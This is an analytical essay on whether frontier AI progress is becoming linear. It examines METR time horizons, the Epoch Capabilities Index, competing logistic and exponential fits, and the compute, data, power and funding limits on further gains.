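# Is AI progress becoming linear? Diminishing returns to research effort and the evidence on the pace of AI

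## What linear progress means and how AI progress is measured

AI progress is the change over time in what AI models can do. Arguments about its pace usually concern the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given date, though most published measurements cover only models that companies have released. People agree that these models keep improving but disagree about how fast. One view is that progress is becoming linear, meaning that the frontier gains roughly the same amount every year. On this view, AI research is getting harder, so a year of a researcher's work produces less progress than it once did, and AI systems provide just enough help to make up the difference.

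The view that AI progress is becoming linear combines three claims: measured gains per year are constant, each unit of human research effort produces less progress than before, and AI help makes up the difference. Each can be true while the others are false. Research effort here means all the inputs to AI research, namely people's labour, the labour of AI systems and the computing power for experiments. The returns to research effort are the extra progress that a given increase in effort produces.

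Suppose a laboratory's 100 researchers raise its best model's score on some index by 10 points this year, but the same people working in the same way would add only 5 points next year. If AI tools let each of them get twice as much done (researchers call this an uplift of two), and progress keeps pace with the work done, the gain is 10 points again and the line stays straight. With an uplift of three, the gain is 15 points and the line bends upward, even though the same human effort achieves less without AI than it did before. The laboratory could also gain 10 points by hiring another 100 people and using no AI. If research never got harder, the original staff could gain 10 points each year without any help. A straight line is therefore evidence that yearly gains are constant, but by itself it is not evidence that research is getting harder or that AI is speeding it up.

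### Growth and the choice of axis

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Its standard mathematical form is the logistic curve,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. With a ceiling of 100 and r equal to 1 per year, the curve stands at about 2 four years before the inflection point, then at 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 in the years that follow. Someone who saw only the first few values would call the growth exponential, since each is about two and a half times the last. Someone who saw only 27, 50 and 73 would call it linear. This is why curve-fitting settles so little early on: as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*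 warns, small differences in data from the left side of a logistic curve can produce wildly different ceilings.

Whether progress is called linear also depends on the axis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, close to the pace METR has measured since 2023.

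| Months elapsed | Time horizon | Hours gained in the last four months | Doublings since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 0 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 | 3 |

After two years the horizon is 64 hours. Plotted in hours, the record is an exponential curve. The last column gives the horizon's base-2 logarithm, and plotted that way the record is a straight line that rises by three each year, so it can correctly be called exponential or linear. On the logarithmic axis, progress speeds up only if the doubling time gets shorter. Analysts often take the logarithm before fitting a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this, so an exponential fit in that report corresponds to a double exponential in hours.

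Percentage scores bring a different complication because they stop at 100%. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines four charts in which the management professor Ethan Mollick fitted exponential curves to scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). One of the curves, if extended, would have passed 100% within weeks. The essay concludes that the data fit logistic growth, which levels off, better than exponential growth, and this is a valid criticism of the curves. But the 100% limit comes from the test. A model that already answers 95% of the questions correctly has little room to raise its score, however much it improves, so a flattening percentage score is weak evidence that ability is flattening too.

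### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and a program that lets it act step by step, then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

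probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the task's length for a human and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit estimates a horizon h, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and a slope β. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions that the slope determines how quickly success changes with task length, and therefore the 80% horizon.

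If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to h / (h + t). A model with a four-hour horizon then has a predicted success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its predicted success rate is 67% on two-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks.

An hour on this scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person who comes to it without background, such as a new hire or a contractor. The model usually takes much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual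 computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Time-horizon estimates are not very precise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a human eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of those 31. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

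Errors in the human task timings affect METR's estimates of time horizons more than its estimates of how fast those horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the timings through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

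METR replaced the suite in November 2026. The new one has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. For instance, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can grade excludes such work.

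### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses a different problem. Benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, so no single one spans many years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines several dozen benchmarks into one score per model. Not every model has taken every test, but enough models have taken several for Epoch AI to link the tests together. The statistical model, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* sets it out, is

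score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the whole table of scores. A model ranks as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as hard if capable models do badly on it. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark stands two units above its difficulty and a model that scores 27% stands one unit below, so the two models are three units apart.

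Those raw units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI stretches and shifts them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the estimated distance between those two models. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. The scale also has no true zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than a model at 130.

It is harder to say whether the points are equal to one another. Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend shows progress getting faster or slower. The y-axis essay argues that this equality comes from the logistic function, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and stretch. Without that assumption, the data determine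 only the order of the models. Any transformation that keeps the order would fit the data, including one that turns a straight line into a curve.

The objection matters most for small changes of slope, and for periods when the mix of benchmarks was changing along with the models. It matters less for the index's overall trend, which, according to the essay itself, would look much the same under other reasonable functions. Index points also don't directly measure usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

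The ECI and the time horizon agree closely, even though the ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon grows exponentially. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so twenty points would mean four doublings, or a horizon sixteen times as long. The y-axis essay finds a similar pattern in METR's data, where each additional 6% of tasks solved goes with about one doubling. It suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them.

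The same essay shows the problem with treating every hour of time horizon as an equal gain in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, just under five. Measured in hours, that one update was a larger advance than all earlier AI research put together, which is hard to believe. A logarithmic scale gives a more sensible answer, but equal steps on it are not exactly equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

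### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Measures of a model's inputs are easier to define. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that achieves the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from algorithmic progress.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, and a year later trains its successor with four times as many. During that year, its researchers also find methods that reach any given ability with a third of the compute. Effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times, so matching the successor with the old methods would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If every tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points to an index of ability, the year's gain is about 11 points. If effective compute grows 12 times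 again each year, the index keeps rising by about 11 points a year, which is linear progress.

If research then gets harder and the next year's efficiency gain is only 1.5-fold, effective compute grows 6 times and the index gains about 8 points. To stay on the linear trend, the company must either train with eight times the compute instead of four or get more out of its research, for example by using AI to help. The claim about linear progress refers to the second option.

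Even in the example's good years, each 11-point step took four times as much training compute as the step before it. That is a diminishing return to compute, which is easy to confuse with a diminishing return to research effort, but it would occur even if research were not getting harder.

Real efficiency gains, unlike the threefold gain above, vary with the scale of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures: one design change might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on the scale used for the comparison.

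### Who holds what

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* argues that progress is levelling off, because benchmark scores follow S-curves whose upper part is already visible. Epoch AI reports steady progress, with the ECI frontier rising in a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI help is speeding up progress. Cotra's main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one company, the developer of the Claude models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that charts of AI progress describe real work at all, because data from inside OpenAI and Google point to far shorter task horizons than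 the charts show. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts would predict.

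## What benchmark trends show about the shape of progress

Epoch AI has analysed the trend in its index three times. The first analysis found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, the second that most measures of ability had accelerated, and the latest that the record score is rising linearly. These findings are compatible because they cover different periods and compare the data with different alternatives.

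### Epoch AI's three analyses

In its first analysis, Epoch AI looked at 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 points at which the best ECI score rose. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that met there, and it picked the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

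Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line still did better, by a factor of 13.5 on one score and 5.7 on the other. It also did better in 80 to 90% of 2,000 random resamplings of the data. The bend is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so this analysis does not show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

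Epoch AI made that comparison in the April 2026 report, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To test the curves, it fitted each one to the data up to some date and measured how badly it predicted the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the test.

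Three of the four measures had sped up. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted those three best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so it was unclear from the data up to April 2026 whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

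A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) at such a restricted setting. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

This test was better suited to finding acceleration than a slowdown. The eight candidates did not include a logistic curve, and Epoch AI constrained the curved ones so that they could only bend upward. A slowdown could have appeared only as a flatter second line.

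For the third analysis, Epoch AI used ECI data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the 10 other record-setters since GPT-4. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line. All 13 reasoning models lie within about two points of their line. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

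Progress looks much less regular over shorter stretches. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the record climbed at a rate of 21 points a year. From then until mid-August the rate was below 3, because Claude Fable 5 beat the April record by less than a point and no later model in the data scored higher. The rate also depends on the starting point. Measured from o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini, the rate up to GPT-5 is only 11.5 points a year, and progress appears to speed up after GPT-5.

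The scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which equals more than five months of progress at the trend rate. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data. Gemini 3 Pro ranked above GPT-5.2 in the data for the first analysis and slightly below it in the data for the third.

The line reaches 168.8 when extended to early December 2026, and a new record then should fall between 165 and 175. The index seems to have stayed on trend. In a note of 5 December 2026, METR discussed why OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had departed from its trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, had not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A straight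 ECI line therefore does not guarantee that every other measure of progress is straight.

The ECI also leaves out unreleased models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, which has such models, is now progressing about twice as fast as it did in the past.

### How progress can speed up and still be linear

A hypothetical index starts at 100, gains 8 points a year for two years, then gains 15 points a year for two more, reaching 146. Its progress accelerated over the four years, since the later gains are almost twice the earlier ones, but was linear over the last two. Both descriptions are correct, and the first and third analyses differ in much the same way.

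The analyses disagree about when the change happened, probably because their methods differ. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at about 132.6. That gap of almost five points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The third analysis allowed a gap between the lines at that date, but the first required them to meet, so its fit had to treat the jump as part of the slope. This probably explains why the first analysis put the bend five months before the first reasoning model and found a slightly steeper line after it.

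Forecasts depend on whether the pace changed once or keeps changing. If it changed once, another year should bring about 14 points. If 2024 was the early part of a smooth acceleration, another year should bring more. If the extra speed came from a source that will run out, the pace could fall back towards the old one. Epoch AI does not identify a single cause. Over the same few months, companies trained models to reason in writing, used much more reinforcement learning, and let models spend more computing power on each answer.

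### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon shows a similar speed-up. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. A few months later, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought the horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

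In January 2026, METR revised its time-horizon estimates using 228 tasks, up from 170. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, and the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the revised data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

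The ECI implies a similar pace. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to one doubling. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling about every 4.3 months.

The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals. The first five estimates come from the original task suite and the last from the revised one.

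| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 46 minutes to 2 hours 43 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes to 4 hours 31 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 48 minutes |
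| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 5 to 66 hours |

The top of the interval is four times the bottom for GPT-5 and twelve times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.6. At a doubling every four months, a twelvefold range is more than a year of progress. The intervals widened because few tasks in the suite are still hard for the newest models. METR (2026) explains in a progress report that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks, most of which METR has not timed people on.

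For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, but still regards it as evidence of unexpectedly fast progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that forecast already looked too low.

Analysis choices affect time horizon estimates more as AI models solve more of the tasks in METR's suite. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in early 2026, the horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier ones changed less, which made the trend slightly less steep. An analysis by ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

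METR's data also have gaps. METR has limited capacity, and its list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, whose Pro version set an ECI record in April 2026. That same month, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

METR's new suite extended the chart in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is evidence against an early slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* had expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027,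 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but growth on METR's measure had not slowed by November 2026.

The results of Nguyen and Fithian imply that doubling a model's time horizon takes a smaller gain in ability below 30 minutes than above it. If so, progress may have been faster than the horizons suggest. Horizons stayed below 30 minutes from GPT-4 in 2023 until late 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes. Doublings have come faster since then, even though each would have required a larger gain in ability.

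### The case for a levelling curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the same data support a very different conclusion. They use METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

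The paper's simpler analysis fits one logistic curve to the horizon without taking logarithms. The best-fit curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 91 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling of this curve must be near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

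The second model separates two technologies. One is the base model, which companies improve with more data and larger training runs. The other is reasoning. For a model with release date d, the horizon is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)),

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability and the two γs are constants that set the scale. For a model that doesn't reason, r is zero. In the main version both b and r are logistic curves. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept the total rising. Unless another breakthrough of the same size follows, the total levels off too. The model's path stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

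The argument depends on multiplication. A logistic curve grows almost exponentially well before its inflection point and is nearly flat well after it. Suppose two such curves, each with a growth rate of 1, have inflection points several years apart. Their product grows at a rate of 2 at first, then at 1 once the first curve levels off, and at almost zero once the second does. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of technologies. A series of separate advances can therefore look like one long exponential.

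But in the simplified model behind the proof, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's measured growth rate rose between 2019 and 2025. The fitted model can allow for that rise because reasoning contributes nothing until 2024 and then adds new growth. The theorem shows how rapid growth could give way to a plateau, but it does not describe how the horizon has changed so far.

The result also depends on the choice of a logistic curve for each technology. A logistic curve always levels off, so the data determine only when the plateau comes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built in unless breakthroughs occur. Little evidence supports its date. Only seven of the 15 models are reasoning models, and the estimated inflection point for reasoning is more than six months after the newest of those seven.

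The claim about base models is also doubtful. On Epoch AI's index, non-reasoning models improved steadily through GPT-4.5 in February 2025, three months after the supposed inflection point in base ability. GPT-4.5 scored about two points above the trend line for these models. The series ends there because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

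Ge and colleagues also report that their curves fit better than METR's. The average squared error is 27 for the single logistic curve, 204 for the two-technology model and 340 for METR's exponential. The logistic curves score better partly because the errors are measured in minutes. A prediction of 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a prediction of 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 137 is wrong by less than 10% and adds 169. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. METR fits its exponential by minimising error in the logarithm of the horizon, where a factor of two counts equally at any length.

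The fitting method may matter as much as the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues also tried a version of their model with exponential curves for both technologies, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's single exponential. This version reduces to METR's model if reasoning contributes nothing, so it should have been able to match METR's error. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the models minimise different quantities and are all tested on the data used to fit them.

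### The forecasts against later models

Ge and colleagues proposed the better test of waiting for new data to see which model had forecast it. Some of that data already existed. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the paper's 15 AI models do not include it. The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was well above the ceiling of the single logistic curve, although its confidence interval included that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and its entire confidence interval, which started at just over five hours, was above the ceiling.

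The table compares several simple forecasts for November 2026 with METR's later result. Every forecast except the logistic curve starts from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the last model in the paper's data.

| Assumption | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | about 3 hours |
| Same gain in minutes each month as from September 2024 to November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | about 9 hours |
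| Doubling every four months | about 22 hours |
| METR's result for GPT-6 Astra | about a work week, or 40 hours |

In the second row, Ge and colleagues conclude that progress is "plateauing or possibly linear". They mean linear in hours, which is far slower than a straight line on the ECI, since that corresponds to exponential growth in hours. The horizon clearly has not grown linearly in hours.

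The two-technology model is harder to check because it was supposed to match METR's exponential until July 2026. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it would reach between five and six hours by then. With reasoning at its inflection point and gains in base ability mostly exhausted, the total could at most roughly double again, so the plateau should be around 11 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about that level in February, and GPT-6 Astra is far beyond it.

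METR's original exponential was also too low, by a factor of more than four. Ge and colleagues were right that the data did not rule out a change in the growth rate, but the rate rose instead of falling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts their projection first in a list of failed forecasts of levelling off, which also includes years of official predictions that the growth of solar power was about to stall.

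These comparisons are rough because the result for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different task suite and the projections depend a good deal on the starting model. Starting from the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a doubling every four months gives 39 hours, almost exactly the later result. The failure of one logistic forecast shows that a good fit to 15 past models was poor evidence that levelling off had begun, though growth could still level off in the future.

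### What the benchmarks cover

All of these trends cover a narrow range of work. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and companies have worked hard to improve both. A computer can check most answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. WeirdML V2, the one measure in its test that showed no acceleration, is a coding benchmark, so even some kinds of programming may not have seen the speed-up.

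METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions and success criteria. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's November update also suggests there is a gap. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to open-ended tasks because success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm. One such task is choosing a new research direction, which matters for whether AI can speed up AI research.

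Data from inside OpenAI and Google also suggest that models handle shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks indicate. Naam converted ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared them with the task lengths that models handle at the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The shape of progress depends less on the size of the gap between checkable and open-ended work than on whether that gap is growing. Suppose horizons for open-ended work are 40 times shorter than horizons for checkable work, but both double every four months. Open-ended work then follows the same exponential path about 21 months behind. METR has found roughly this pattern in the domains it has compared, where horizons differ greatly in length but grow at similar exponential rates. If horizons for open-ended work double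 more slowly, the delay keeps growing, and benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress in general.

There is not yet enough evidence to choose between these two possibilities. METR's judgment tasks were new in November 2026, so they show a level at one date but not a trend. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizons grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations. That favours a widening gap, but four months at one company is a short record, and the ECI has gone nearly as long with almost no gain before returning to its trend.

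## The compute, data and money behind the trend

The ECI could rise in a straight line even if AI research were not getting any harder. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and computer hardware on the forum LessWrong, and others argue that a model's ability rises with the logarithm of the resources put into it. Companies have increased those resources exponentially, so ability has risen linearly. On this view, returns to resources diminish steeply but never reach zero, and progress slows only to the extent that growth in resources slows.

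Let E be effective compute and k the number of index points that a tenfold rise in E adds. Ability is then

C = C₀ + k log₁₀(E / E₀).

If E grows by a factor g every year, the index gains k log₁₀ g points a year, however large E is. With k = 10, the twelvefold annual growth in the earlier example adds about 11 points a year. If training compute doubled each year instead of growing fourfold as in that example, its growth on a logarithmic scale would halve, because a fourfold rise is two doublings.

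| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 10.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 7.8 |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 3.5 times | 5.4 |
| none | 3 times | 3 times | 4.8 |

If growth in compute slows but algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the yearly gain falls by a little over a quarter. If algorithmic progress slows in step with compute, the gain falls by half. Progress remains linear in both cases, but slower.

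Fourfold annual growth in training compute is hard to pay for because it compounds to about a thousandfold in five years. At constant prices, a training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 trillion. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would still cost about $190 billion. Once a company could no longer raise its spending, its compute would grow only as fast as prices fell, and in this example the yearly gain from training compute would drop from 6 points to 1.5. Nesov expects a slowdown of this kind between 2029 and 2032. Progress would then be about three times slower, so an improvement that recently took two and a half years would take eight.

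Some people reply that AI's economic effects are growing exponentially, whatever an index shows. Nesov answers that sales of almost any new technology grow exponentially at first. The speed-up of 2024 is a more serious difficulty. The slope of the ECI roughly doubled that year but the growth rate of training compute did not, so something other than compute must have changed.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

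*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies similar reasoning to METR's time horizon. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates of roughly three to four times a year from 2019 to 2025. Given these premises, the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to that of compute. If the horizon doubles every seven months and the growth rate of compute then halves, the doubling time becomes fourteen months.

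The delays add up over a long forecast. Whitfill and colleagues find that if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI models will reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the trend simply continued. They describe their experimental evidence for the theory as limited.

The model rules out a software-only singularity, or runaway progress in which AI keeps improving AI on a fixed stock of hardware. If compute stops growing, so does the horizon, however much AI systems help with research. Anyone who thinks AI help can make up for slower compute growth therefore rejects a premise of the model, not just its forecast. The horizon's growth rate has also roughly doubled since 2024 without a matching change in compute growth, which contradicts the model's assumption that the ratio between the two rates is fixed.

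Algorithmic progress probably still depends partly on compute growth, because some new methods help only in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers couldn't use methods that work only at the next scale up. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Scale changes little in that time, so their estimates should include little progress that depends on larger runs.

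In a July 2026 note, METR researchers listed shortages of data, training compute, compute for running models, and experiments as reasons an acceleration might not last. They did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How close the limits are

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the edition of 10 November 2026, by a panel of 12 under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. The panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling, the use of ever more compute and data. It now finds that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase of progress to rely on smarter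 algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason, and does not forecast that progress will stop.

How soon data runs short depends on the size of training runs. According to an estimate from late 2024, the supply of natural text would not seriously interfere with training until runs reached about 6 × 10^27 operations. Companies might be able to stretch that supply to cover runs of 5 × 10^28, for example by training on the same text several times. A company whose runs use 10^26 operations would reach the lower figure in about three years if it made them four times larger each year.

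The AI100 panel finds that more money is going into data centres and chips than went into earlier booms, but it sees no payoff so far in national economic statistics or in what companies earn on their investment. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so the commitments may be reasonable, but they depend on rapid growth continuing.

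Electricity supply grows far more slowly than training compute has. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres' electricity consumption will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the agency also points to delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Companies can increase training compute faster than the power supply grows for a while, by using more efficient chips or giving a single training run a larger share of their machines. Local opposition is another obstacle. Constantin notes that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

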